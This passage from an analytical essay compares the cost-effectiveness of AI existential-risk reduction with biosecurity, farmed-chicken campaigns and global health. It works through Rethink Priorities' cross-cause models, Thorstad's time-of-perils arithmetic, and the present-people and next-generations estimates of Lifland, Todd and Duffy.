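The user who recorded the results described the existential risk inputs as placeholders, and the Rethink Priorities team agrees. The team had meant the defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but its staff couldn't agree on the values. A reader noticed that a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, even though extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely. In response, a team member advised putting "very little trust" in the defaults. He added that much of the value of the natural disaster and biosecurity projects came from preventing smaller disasters.

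Another reader calculated that the AI programme's inputs imply a reduction in existential risk of about 0.6% over the next century, at a cost of $8 billion to $20 billion. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the programme reduces risk by 3 to 7.5 basis points per billion dollars. If it means 0.6% of a 5% risk, the reduction is 0.15 to 0.4 basis points per billion.

The output fits the lower figure better. A score of 154 DALYs per $1,000 equals 154 million DALYs per $1 billion. Eight billion people living for 1,000 years each would live 8 trillion years in total, so removing one basis point of risk saves about 800 million years. The programme therefore removes about 0.2 basis points per billion dollars. This costs roughly $6,500 per present life saved, about twice as much as saving a life through the best global health charities.

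Two features of the model lower AI's score. The first is the 1,000-year limit, since Rethink Priorities found that existential risk projects dominate in expected value when the far future is included. The second is that the model covers extinction and smaller disasters but no other existential catastrophe, so a project would get no credit for preventing a permanent AI-backed dictatorship.

### The 2026 version

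Rethink Priorities later built tools for dividing money between causes and for combining moral views. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a new model to divide them among other funds. The recipients include GiveWell's All Grants Fund, three animal welfare funds and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund represents AI safety, so the model scores an existing funder rather than a hypothetical programme.

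Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives scores for a donor who cares only about humans and puts some weight on the far future. The scores use data from 31 March 2026, and the team has since revised the method.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear weapons fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
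| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's risk-neutral score is a tenth of the score for biosecurity or nuclear weapons, which is the limit for a practical tie. All three score vastly higher than GiveWell because their scores include the value of preserving future generations.

The last column gives less and less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile, and none to the top 0.1%. The scores of all three catastrophic risk funds turn negative, and the AI fund's is by far the worst. This happens because the funds' risk-neutral scores depend on those top outcomes. For the AI fund, the top outcomes add about 2.8 × 10³¹ to the average and all other outcomes subtract about 2.7 × 10³¹. The risk-neutral score is the difference, so making the top outcomes 4% less valuable would reduce it to zero. For Sentinel Bio, the top outcomes outweigh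 everything else by more than 20 to 1, so they would have to lose about 96% of their value before the score reached zero.

These scores depend on guesses about the size of each risk and how far projects can reduce it. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists both among its uncertain inputs, and notes that small changes in how total extinction risk is divided among AI, biology and nuclear weapons can shift a large share of the money. The fund's home page, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports less confidence in the split among these three risks than in the rest of the allocation. The tenfold gap is therefore weak evidence that biosecurity beats AI. A more specific concern is that the AI fund's good and bad effects nearly cancel, so a modest change in the assumed chance of harm could reverse its score.

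The Cross-Cause Fund's actual allocation combines 14 worldviews, some of which give no weight to the far future, and spreads money as returns diminish, so it is not a ranking by value per dollar. A reader who thought AI would soon make ordinary charity obsolete asked why 46% was going to animal welfare. Rethink Priorities replied that it had already cut the value of all non-AI funds by 40% for this reason, a figure it chose after informally asking several people. Raising the cut to 90% gave AI hardly any more money. Under worldviews that rule out long shots, AI doesn't become a better option just because the alternatives become less effective, and the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

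### From a grant to basis points

A training grant shows how to build a project estimate. The MATS programme reports that 80% of its trainees go on to safety work. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $10 million | Known |
| People trained | 200 | Easy to count |
| Trainees who go on to work in safety | 160 | Measured, though by the programme itself |
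| Those who wouldn't have done so otherwise | 40 | Guess, which a comparison with rejected applicants could improve |
| Extra years of safety work, at five each | 200 | Guess now, measurable later |
| Cost of employing them, at $200,000 a year | $40 million | Roughly known |
| Risk removed if all the work helps, at 0.001 basis points a year | 0.2 basis points | Guess |
| Risk removed if 30% of the work does equal harm | 0.08 basis points | Guess |

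The total cost is $50 million because it includes pay for the extra researchers. The grant therefore reduces AI risk by 1.6 basis points per billion dollars and saves a present life for about $780, making it nearly four times as cost-effective as the best global health charities.

The assumed effect per year of work isn't obviously generous. At that rate, a field of 1,100 people would remove about 11 basis points (0.11 percentage points) of risk in ten years, before allowing for harm. But no measurement supports the assumption, and it affects the result far more than anything a programme can measure. If only 60% of trainees went into safety, the result would only fall from 1.6 to 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, because the salary bill would fall too. If a year of work removed a tenth as much risk, the result would fall tenfold, and saving a life would cost $7,800.

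The chance of harm matters just as much. If 55% of the work is helpful instead of 70%, the grant lowers extinction risk by 0.4 basis points per billion dollars and only just matches global health. If 45% is helpful, the grant makes extinction more likely.

### How safety work can backfire

Safety work could do harm most directly by speeding up dangerous AI. People who train in safety may take jobs making AI more capable, and techniques that make AI easier to control also make it more useful and profitable. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year sooner adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, because there is less time to prepare. Each day of delay or speed-up then changes the risk by about 0.27 basis points. The training grant removes 0.2 basis points if all the safety work helps, so a speed-up of about 18 hours would cancel the benefit.

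Four trainees who each spend five years making AI more capable could bring it forward by about 18 hours, if 10,000 people work on this and progress is proportional to their number. The effect per trainee is probably smaller in practice, since companies could have hired someone else and extra staff rarely speed up research in proportion. If nine in ten of these trainees took jobs that equally good people would have filled, it would take 40 trainees to have the same effect. Even so, a programme that sends many of its graduates to AI companies needs to know what they do there.

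Policy work carries a different danger. Rethink Priorities notes that one bad intervention can make related ones less likely to succeed, and thinks this may be most serious for AI, where several groups try to influence the same governments. Two malaria charities in different countries rarely reduce each other's chances of success in this way.

Larger budgets don't necessarily help. A reader of the 2023 model thought that $8 billion should buy much more than a 3% chance of success. A team member agreed that so much money might well be more likely to change something, but suggested also assuming a lower chance that the change would be good.

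Clatterbuck tentatively sorted some AI projects by this kind of risk. She put governance and evaluations of AI systems among the safer ones. A pause in AI development seemed somewhat riskier, because less scrupulous developers might get ahead. Building new AI agents seemed riskiest, despite a potentially high expected value. Some biosecurity projects are unusually safe, such as protective equipment and air filters, which are unlikely to cause a pandemic and also help against ordinary disease. Searching for dangerous viruses is much riskier, since the findings could reach someone who wants to use them.

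Donors who dislike risk will reach different conclusions depending on what they most want to avoid. Those who want to avoid the worst possible future may favour work to prevent extinction even more than an expected-value ranking does, provided the work is unlikely to backfire. Those who want to avoid wasting money or doing harm will prefer global health or animal welfare. Clatterbuck reports that for this second group, and for anyone who distrusts bets with unknown odds, the more speculative existential risk projects quickly become worse than doing nothing.

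### Average projects and the best charities

Comparisons like these can be unfair to AI safety work. GiveWell's charities and the leading chicken campaigns were selected as the best of many, whereas the 2023 model's AI entry is a generic programme that nobody selected for quality.

The estimate for chickens also relies partly on past averages. In Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, an update on the fund's first payout of over $700,000, a staff member explains how the team estimated hens helped per dollar. The team used a charity evaluator's range of 2 to 44 for The Humane League, a leading campaign group, and the group's own report of two hens freed per dollar between 2015 and 2024. They multiplied the second figure by 6 to 15 to include hens that will leave cages sooner because of the campaigns, then cut it by 70% because an additional dollar probably helps fewer hens than the average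 past dollar did. Weighting the two sources equally gave about 10 hens per dollar. A reader pointed out that the evaluator's figure was also an average and needed some reduction. Applying the full 70% cut to both would roughly halve the result.

Defenders of AI work can reply that the best safety grants may be many times better than a typical one. Suppose safety grants vary as much as the health treatments in Ord's data, where the best is sixty times better than the median. A funder who could identify the best of 100 grants would then do about 15 times as much good per dollar as the average. If the errors in the funder's estimates were twice as widely spread as the true differences between grants (on a logarithmic scale), the funder would still do about five times as much good as the average. That fivefold gain would be just enough to bring the 2023 model's AI programme level with its chicken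 campaign.

But if large funders already pay for the best grants, a new donation pays for the weakest project that still meets their standard. The average of past successes then overstates what the donation achieves, as it does for hens. The reply is stronger for a donor who can find good projects that the large funders have missed, and finding them is plausible while grantmakers are so short of time.

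Outsiders can't easily check whether a particular fund manages this. Longview sends reports on its Frontier AI Fund directly to donors instead of publishing them, so that the fund can support confidential, ambitious or high-variance projects. These may include the exceptional grants the reply depends on, but high variance also raises the chance that a grant does harm.

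## Models of long-run value: how long the benefit of lower risk lasts

The two Rethink Priorities models give different results for AI largely because the 2023 version stops after 1,000 years, while the 2026 version also includes distant generations. Very high scores usually come from multiplying the risk a project removes by the value of everything humanity might do over millions of years. But humanity could survive this century and still die out in the next. So even for someone who cares equally about every generation, the value of lowering risk today depends on how much longer humanity would survive as a result.

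### Why the gain may be worth only one century

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model by Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each brings the same chance of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

> v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

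Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which together make v ÷ r. So

> value of the project = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk adds only one century to the expected future, however high the risk is, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save.

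One century is still a lot of value, because for 8 billion people it comes to 800 billion years of life. But a project that removes a trillionth of the risk gains less than one year of life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

High risk weakens the case for reducing it even more if the reduction is a fixed number of basis points. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% per century, and 0.5 centuries when it is 2%. People who think humanity is in great danger should therefore value each basis point of reduction less, unless they expect the danger to pass.

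The AI programme in the 2023 model removes about 0.2 basis points of extinction risk per billion dollars. With a constant risk of 20% per century, each billion dollars saves 80 million years of life, or 80 DALYs per $1,000. The chicken campaign averts 719 DALYs per $1,000, and GiveWell's minimum standard is 21. AI loses first place to farmed animals by a factor of nine, which is still a practical tie, and stays about four times ahead of global health. Its position relative to pandemics doesn't change, because a basis point of extinction risk has the same value in the formula whatever the cause.

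In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad went further and suggested that preventing malaria might be worth more than preventing pandemics.

The case for reducing AI risk is somewhat stronger if the future improves with time. At 20% risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries if value stays constant, 0.5 if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 if it grows with the square of time. Growth with the square of time would put the AI programme about five times ahead of the chicken campaign. With constant value, lowering the risk in every future century by a tenth gains only five ninths of a century, although it sounds far more ambitious.

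### The time of perils

Under the time-of-perils hypothesis, the value of reducing existential risk is again very large. The hypothesis holds that this risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The table shows the results of Thorstad's formula for several versions of the hypothesis, and how the AI programme then scores against the same two rivals.

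| Extinction risk per century | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk | AI programme, DALYs per $1,000 | Compared with chicken campaign | Compared with GiveWell's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 0.1 centuries | 80 | 9 times behind | 4 times ahead |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 0.4 | 310 | 2 times behind | 15 times ahead |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 0.1% | 2.8 | 2,200 | 3 times ahead | 110 times ahead |
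| 20% for 2 centuries, then 1% | 1.6 | 1,300 | 2 times ahead | 60 times ahead |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 16 | 12,800 | 18 times ahead | 610 times ahead |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.01% | 160 | 128,000 | 180 times ahead | 6,100 times ahead |

The benefit of lower risk lasts long only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards stays very low. At 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting 20 centuries. Even a drop from 20% to 1% per century puts AI risk only slightly ahead of the chicken campaign.

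Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why the risk should fall so far. New technology made the present dangerous, and future technology will be more powerful. He considers three reasons for optimism.

One argument that risk will fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Greater unity between countries, for example, would make governments care about all of humanity instead of only their own citizens. But several countries hold at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could raise the stakes for their governments at most twentyfold.

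Another argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates resources optimally spends more and more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worries are about technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. And countries have an incentive to leave safety spending to each other.

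Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 per century, out of a total existential risk of one in six. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile AI that had defeated everyone on Earth.

### How much confidence the hypothesis needs

The AI programme can have a higher expected value than the chicken campaign even if the time of perils is unlikely. Suppose a donor gives some probability to the version with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, and otherwise expects a risk of 20% forever. The AI programme ranks higher once that probability reaches about 5%. If the later risk is 0.01%, a probability of 0.5% is enough.

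Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought an annual extinction risk of 0.1% was at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01%, about 10,000. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of about 0.018%, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%, would give the same expectation. The reply also quotes Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

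Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists 18 premises that the AI version of the hypothesis may need. Among them are that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, that it stays aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor gains control of it, and that future lives are good. If the premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 hold would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. The first figure is just high enough for AI to rank above the chicken campaign if the later risk is 0.01%, and the second is far too low.

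Rethink Priorities offers these numbers only as illustrations, and they probably understate the chance that all the premises hold, because the premises are related. For example, an AI that can stop engineered pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. Several premises, such as the one about happy digital minds, matter only for the claim that existential risk work is overwhelmingly valuable, and AI risk can rank first without them. Still, a donor who gives to AI risk work because of a 1% chance should know that the bet is very likely to fail.

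### Whether AI itself could end the danger

Thorstad uses a footnote to set aside the argument that matters most here, because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in a paper. Advanced AI might bring civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other existential risk. Less drastically, aligned AI systems could detect new diseases, guard dangerous materials and stop misaligned AI systems before they became powerful.

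If this happened within the century, the dangerous period would last only one century. If the later risk were 0.1% per century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth 20 centuries, or 200 times the value in the simple model. One defender whom Rethink Priorities quotes expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The defender adds that even a 50% chance of reaching such a state gives civilisation half the life expectancy that certainty would.

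A safe AI might not keep other risks low in practice. Preventing every attack with an engineered disease might take more surveillance than people would accept. AI could speed up arms races or the invention of new weapons. Developers might also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it safe, leaving it too weak to handle the other risks.

A system strong enough to prevent extinction for a million years might also be able to keep a dictator's successors in power for that long. This possibility, called lock-in, makes survival less clearly good. But it gives lasting value to work on who controls AI and what goals it has, because that work could change the whole future even if extinction was never likely. The argument therefore supports work on AI risk more than pandemic prevention, which keeps people alive without affecting how the arrival of advanced AI turns out.

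The size of this advantage depends on how the risks interact. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* points out that alignment work is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon anyway, and much more if aligned AI would make such a war less likely. In the second case, the value of AI work would include reducing the risks that other causes address, which could put it ahead of pandemic work, with which it is nearly tied.

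### Growth, later dangers and effects that fade

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, extends the simple model by working in years instead of centuries. It combines four patterns of risk with five paths for the value of each year. Risk can stay constant, follow a time-of-perils pattern, pass through two dangerous periods called "great filters", or fall exponentially. Value can stay constant, grow in proportion to time, time squared or time cubed, or follow a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at a cap.

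The next table shows the gain from removing 0.01% of the existing extinction risk for five years. The unit is one year of the world as it is now.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
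| Falling exponentially | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The largest result is about 100 million times the smallest. Within the time-of-perils row alone, moving from constant to cubic value multiplies the gain by about six million. A second great filter reduces the value by only about a fifth. These results therefore depend less on whether danger will return than on how good the future could become.

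At 20% risk per century, removing 0.01% of the risk for five years lowers total risk by about 0.011 basis points, which the AI programme would achieve for roughly $56 million. If risk and value both stay constant, the AI programme is about a tenth as cost-effective as the chicken campaign. It is about half as cost-effective if value grows linearly, and five times as cost-effective if value grows quadratically. In a "time of perils", where risk is high now but later falls, the AI programme is more cost-effective even with constant value, though by less than a factor of two. It beats GiveWell's minimum standard in every case.

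*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside review, argues that existential risk work is astronomically valuable only if value grows cubically or logistically. Ranking first among causes requires much less value, so AI risk can rank first with far less growth.

In the simplest case, a project whose effect lasts 50 years is worth almost ten times as much as one whose effect lasts five. Extending the effect to 2,000 years multiplies the value by only another nine, because humanity may not be around to benefit. Muñoz Morán suspects that few effects last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else would probably have done something similar before long.

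### Other causes can have lasting effects too

None of these calculations count any far-future benefits from the rival causes. Alexandrie and Eden question this omission in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023). The usual case for preventing extinction assumes that the population would recover from any smaller disaster. If it doesn't, a disaster that kills half of humanity could halve the population of every later century, and saving a life today could add people to every later century.

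Recovery depends on how many children people choose to have, and economists explain this choice in different ways.

- In the Malthusian model, land and other natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, the survivors have more resources each, so they can afford larger families until the population returns to its old level.
- If social norms fix the size of families, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population stays smaller by the same percentage.
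- In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, a disaster leaves more machines and buildings per worker, so wages rise. Parents can afford more children, but time away from work also costs them more. With Alexandrie and Eden's settings, the population partly recovers from losses below 13%. Larger losses grow over time, because the cost of parents' time outweighs their higher income.

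A war that destroys half the people and half the capital leaves wages and wealth per person unchanged. Families therefore have no economic reason to change size, so the loss is permanent in the Barro-Becker model too. By the same reasoning, the gain from a project that adds people and capital together is also permanent.

Alexandrie and Eden propose combining malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of investment for each person saved, which matches the world's average capital per person. Spending $100 this way saves about 0.0022 lives, which raises today's population by a tiny proportion and all future populations by the same proportion. If the future would otherwise hold 10²⁴ people, that adds about 275 billion lives. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had earlier estimated 200 million lives per $100 for biosecurity, less than a thousandth as many.

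The result doesn't carry over to AI. The biosecurity estimate implies that a billion dollars removes only 0.00002 basis points of extinction risk, whereas the AI programme in the 2023 model removes 0.2, which is 10,000 times as much. A billion dollars spent on nets and capital raises the population by 0.00028%, which is worth as much as removing 0.028 basis points of extinction risk. The AI programme would stay about seven times ahead of that spending.

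Global health does better if social norms determine family size, because the lives saved then have lasting effects without any extra capital. At $3,000 per life, spending $1 billion on global health raises the expected population by as much as removing 0.42 basis points of extinction risk would. Global health would then be twice as effective as the AI programme. The size of the future doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally.

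Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their estimate literally, because it assumes that one model of fertility holds indefinitely. They also note that AI could bring back Malthusian conditions if machine workers and capital multiplied until they ran short of energy or land. Saving a life today would then have no lasting effect on population size, and preventing extinction would regain its advantage over saving lives.

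### Whether survival leads to a great future

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum disputes estimates that multiply a reduction in risk by the expected number of future lives. The contributor gets roughly 3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar from a risk reduction of about two basis points per billion dollars and an expected future of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives. This calculation assumes that preventing extinction makes the very best futures more likely in the same proportion as mediocre ones. The contributor thinks preventing extinction mostly leads to futures only slightly better than extinction, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later. The measurable effects of aid programmes tend to fade within decades, so a claim that an effect lasts for millions of years needs strong evidence.

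A reader answered with the case of a healthy 22-year-old on a desert island who must make a dangerous week-long voyage to reach safety. Surviving the voyage probably gives the traveller a normal lifespan, not just one more week. The contributor still expected the best futures to become only infinitesimally more likely.

The reader is right about proportions in Thorstad's simple model. If later risks don't depend on how humanity got through this century, raising the chance of surviving it by 1% also raises the chance of reaching any later century by 1%. The objection is stronger when it concerns the kind of world that needs rescuing. A civilisation that only just avoids an AI disaster may be careless, and more likely than average to destroy itself later. That would reduce the value of the rescue, but only to almost nothing if later disaster were nearly certain.

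The contributor also argues that if AI replaced humanity, the AI systems might live valuable lives, whereas an engineered pandemic would leave no such successors. For anyone who finds this plausible, extinction by AI is a smaller loss than extinction by disease, so AI risk could rank below pandemics.

### Giving less weight to distant forecasts

David Bernard's *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, published by Rethink Priorities, estimates how quickly forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons, and applies shrinkage separately to each future year. Bernard used eight trials of aid programmes, including cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya. He predicted each trial's later results from its earlier ones, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the predictions with what happened. He then extrapolated the growth in error far beyond the data. The summary reports that an estimated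 benefit keeps 10% of its value after 561 years and 1% after 6,168, but the introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the same percentages.

A constant yearly benefit that lasts a billion years counts for about as much as 1,000 undiscounted years on the first pair of figures and 2,800 on the second. The AI programme would then avert between 165 and 440 DALYs per $1,000. That is 8 to 21 times GiveWell's minimum, but the chicken campaign is still two to four times as cost-effective. If value grows over time, much more of the future still counts after discounting. With linear growth, each distant century counts about as much as the one before.

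The evidence for any particular rate is weak. Rethink Priorities estimates that the error grows by 0.0009 units a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth. A reader also questioned the assumption that the prior stays equally narrow at every time horizon. If the range of plausible effects widens as fast as the forecasting error, estimates of distant effects lose no weight.

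Extinction is also permanent, whereas the income from a cash grant may fade as families spend it or their neighbours catch up. The trials can't capture this difference. It is harder to predict how long humanity would otherwise have lasted and how well people would have lived.

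## Cost-per-life comparisons: counting only present people and the next few generations

Estimates of the long-run value of work on AI risk vary by many powers of ten, because nobody knows how long humanity will last or how good life will become. A donor can avoid both questions by applying the fifth correction, which leaves out distant generations.

### Lifland's comparison for people alive today

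In 2022, several popular posts on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that existential risk would deserve priority even if future people didn't matter. The forecaster Eli Lifland was sceptical and estimated the cost of saving one present life through each cause.

For AI, he started from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He guessed that the spending would continue for 30 years, and used Ord's figure of 10% for the total risk:

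> $3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life

| Cause | Main assumption | Cost per present life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Ten times as cost-effective as global health | $450 |
| Pandemics | About $2.4 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of 5 billion deaths | $1,250 |
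| Global health | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

Removing 1% of a 10% risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 basis points, which at a cost of $3 billion is 3.3 basis points per billion dollars. Lifland wasn't sure whether 80,000 Hours had meant 1% of the risk or a whole percentage point. A whole percentage point would bring the cost down to $37.50 per life.

AI comes first in the table, but Lifland called the causes approximately equal because he thought the estimates too fragile for a tenfold or even hundredfold gap to mean much. The largest figure in the table is only 12 times the smallest. AI leads animal welfare by a factor of 1.2, and the animal figure is a tenth of the global health figure, a ratio based on another forum post. Lifland concluded that putting existential risk clearly first probably requires either caring about future people or defending debatable claims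 about how easily money reduces the risk and how much animals matter.

The order of the three catastrophic risks is even less reliable. Lifland took the pandemic estimate from a paper in which $250 billion removes 1% of the risk, or $104,000 per life saved. The paper called its figure conservative, so he assumed the spending would be about a hundred times more cost-effective. For nuclear war he started from the same $250 billion but made it only ten times more cost-effective. With the hundredfold adjustment, reducing nuclear risk would have cost $125 per life saved, a third of the figure for AI. But that $125 is probably too low, because it combines his 40% chance of any nuclear war with an estimate of 5 billion deaths from a full-scale one.

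### Who dies, and when

Lifland's AI figure assumes that everyone dies, but Ord's 10% also covers existential catastrophes that people survive. Another rough forum calculation assumes that only one existential catastrophe in ten causes extinction, though one of its readers thought that was too low. Using one in ten with Lifland's numbers raises the cost to $3,750 per life, about the same as for global health.

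One of Lifland's readers pointed out that present people will age and die over the century, so they would lose fewer years of life in a later disaster. Suppose the 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average. They would lose 320 billion years of life if a disaster happened now. If it happened in 40 years, perhaps 5.5 billion of them would still be alive, with 25 years left each, and they would lose about 140 billion years. The estimate for AI would fall by more than half. It would fall much less if the disaster happened within ten years.

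A strict rule against counting future beings would lower the estimates for animal welfare most. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and about two years, and companies usually keep cage-free promises by housing the next flock differently, so hardly any hen alive at the time of a donation would benefit. This would remove AI's closest rival from contention in Lifland's table. But few donors hold such a view, and those who don't count the far future usually still count hens that hatch next year.

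Some existential risk work also does little for present people. Refuges and plans for rebuilding civilisation, for example, could prevent extinction in a disaster that still kills almost everyone. Work on pandemics and nuclear war compares better with AI work when distant generations don't count, because it also prevents disasters that fall short of extinction.

### How much the future must count for a clear lead

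Carl Shulman had already calculated a break-even point, which Benjamin Todd reported in an 80,000 Hours newsletter in 2021. If $234 billion or less can lower existential risk by one percentage point, the money saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities do. This break-even point equals 0.43 basis points per billion dollars, almost the same as the one given earlier for charities that save a life for $3,000.

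Todd thought $234 billion could probably buy such a reduction, since the world was then spending under $300 million a year on the top priorities in the field. Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. One older model of AI safety gave a range of $16 to $12,000 per present life saved, or a risk reduction of 78 to 0.1 basis points per billion dollars. A later calculation by Shulman and a co-author put the cost at about $9,000 per life in its more optimistic version, roughly twice that of malaria prevention. A critic replied that even if an effort as large as the Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, reduced the risk by only one percentage point, the cost would be $325 per life. The co-author answered that all such figures must rest partly on intuition, because there is so little evidence about how much any project reduces the risk.

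In reply to Lifland, Todd agreed that putting existential risk first probably requires caring a good deal about future people, and suggested that future generations would need to be worth at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. If they are worth 10 times as much, preventing extinction does 11 times as much good, and on Lifland's numbers the cost of AI work falls from $375 to $34 per life-equivalent. That makes it 13 times as cost-effective as animal welfare work. If they are worth 100 times as much, AI work is about 120 times as cost-effective. The same multiplier applies to pandemic work that prevents extinction, so AI's lead over it doesn't grow.

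If each generation is as large as today's and lasts 30 years, a weight of 10 to 100 corresponds to 300 to 3,000 years of further survival, rather than millions. Todd considered this a moderate demand, since ordinary morality already gives some weight to future generations. For donors who reject that weight, he thought there was a good chance that GiveWell's charities would save present lives more cheaply, after allowing for diminishing returns and the fragility of the estimates.

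### Duffy's model of the next few generations

In 2023, Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, tested a position between these two, which she called the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. It counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally and nobody after that. She based the range on her own family. She was in her early twenties and expected any grandchildren to be born in about 40 years and to live to about 80, which gives 120 years. Great-great-grandchildren born in 100 years with the same lifespan would extend the range to 180 years.

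Duffy then imagined 12 ways a $100 million project on existential risk could turn out. The scenarios aren't specific to AI. They vary the quantities in Clatterbuck's formula, but a project that backfires never does more harm than the good it would have done if it had succeeded.

| Scenario | No effect | Raises risk | Basis points removed per $1 billion if it works | Average | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
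|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 9% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 80% | 9% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 10% | 40.5% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 10% | 9% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 10% | 40.5% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 10% | 9% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 10% | 9% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 10% | 40.5% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 80% | 9% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
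| 11 | 10% | 9% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 80% | 9% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

Duffy rated each scenario's plausibility by how many favourable assumptions it needed. She called the first two extremely plausible, the next three plausible, scenarios 6 to 9 possible, and the last three implausible, because they assume a far larger reduction in risk than even optimistic researchers expect. The ratings are her own judgement, and she thought that even her conservative scenarios might overstate the chance that $100 million changes anything.

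Malaria nets avert 19.1 DALYs per $1,000 in the model. Scenario 1 does slightly worse than nets, and scenarios 2 and 3 do better, but by less than a factor of ten. Duffy puts the threshold for beating nets tenfold at about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which scenarios 4 and 5 roughly meet. Scenarios 6 to 9 beat nets by a factor of 20 to 44.

In most of these scenarios, a project that removes one basis point of risk per billion dollars averts about 117 DALYs per $1,000. If only people alive today counted, with 40 years left each, the figure would be 32. We can use these rates to calculate how much risk a project must remove per billion dollars to match each alternative.

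| Rival | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Break-even over 120–180 years | Break-even for present people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19.1 | 0.16 basis points per $1 billion | 0.6 |
| Chicken campaigns, low weight for hens | 73 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Chicken campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weight | 1,132 | 9.7 | 35 |

At Lifland's estimate of 3.3 basis points of risk removed, AI work is more cost-effective than nets, whether we count only present people or also the next few generations. The AI programme in Rethink Priorities' own 2023 cross-cause model removes about 0.2 basis points, which is barely enough to match nets if the next few generations count and too little if only present people do. Both are far less cost-effective than chicken campaigns if chickens get the higher weight.

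### The weight of a hen

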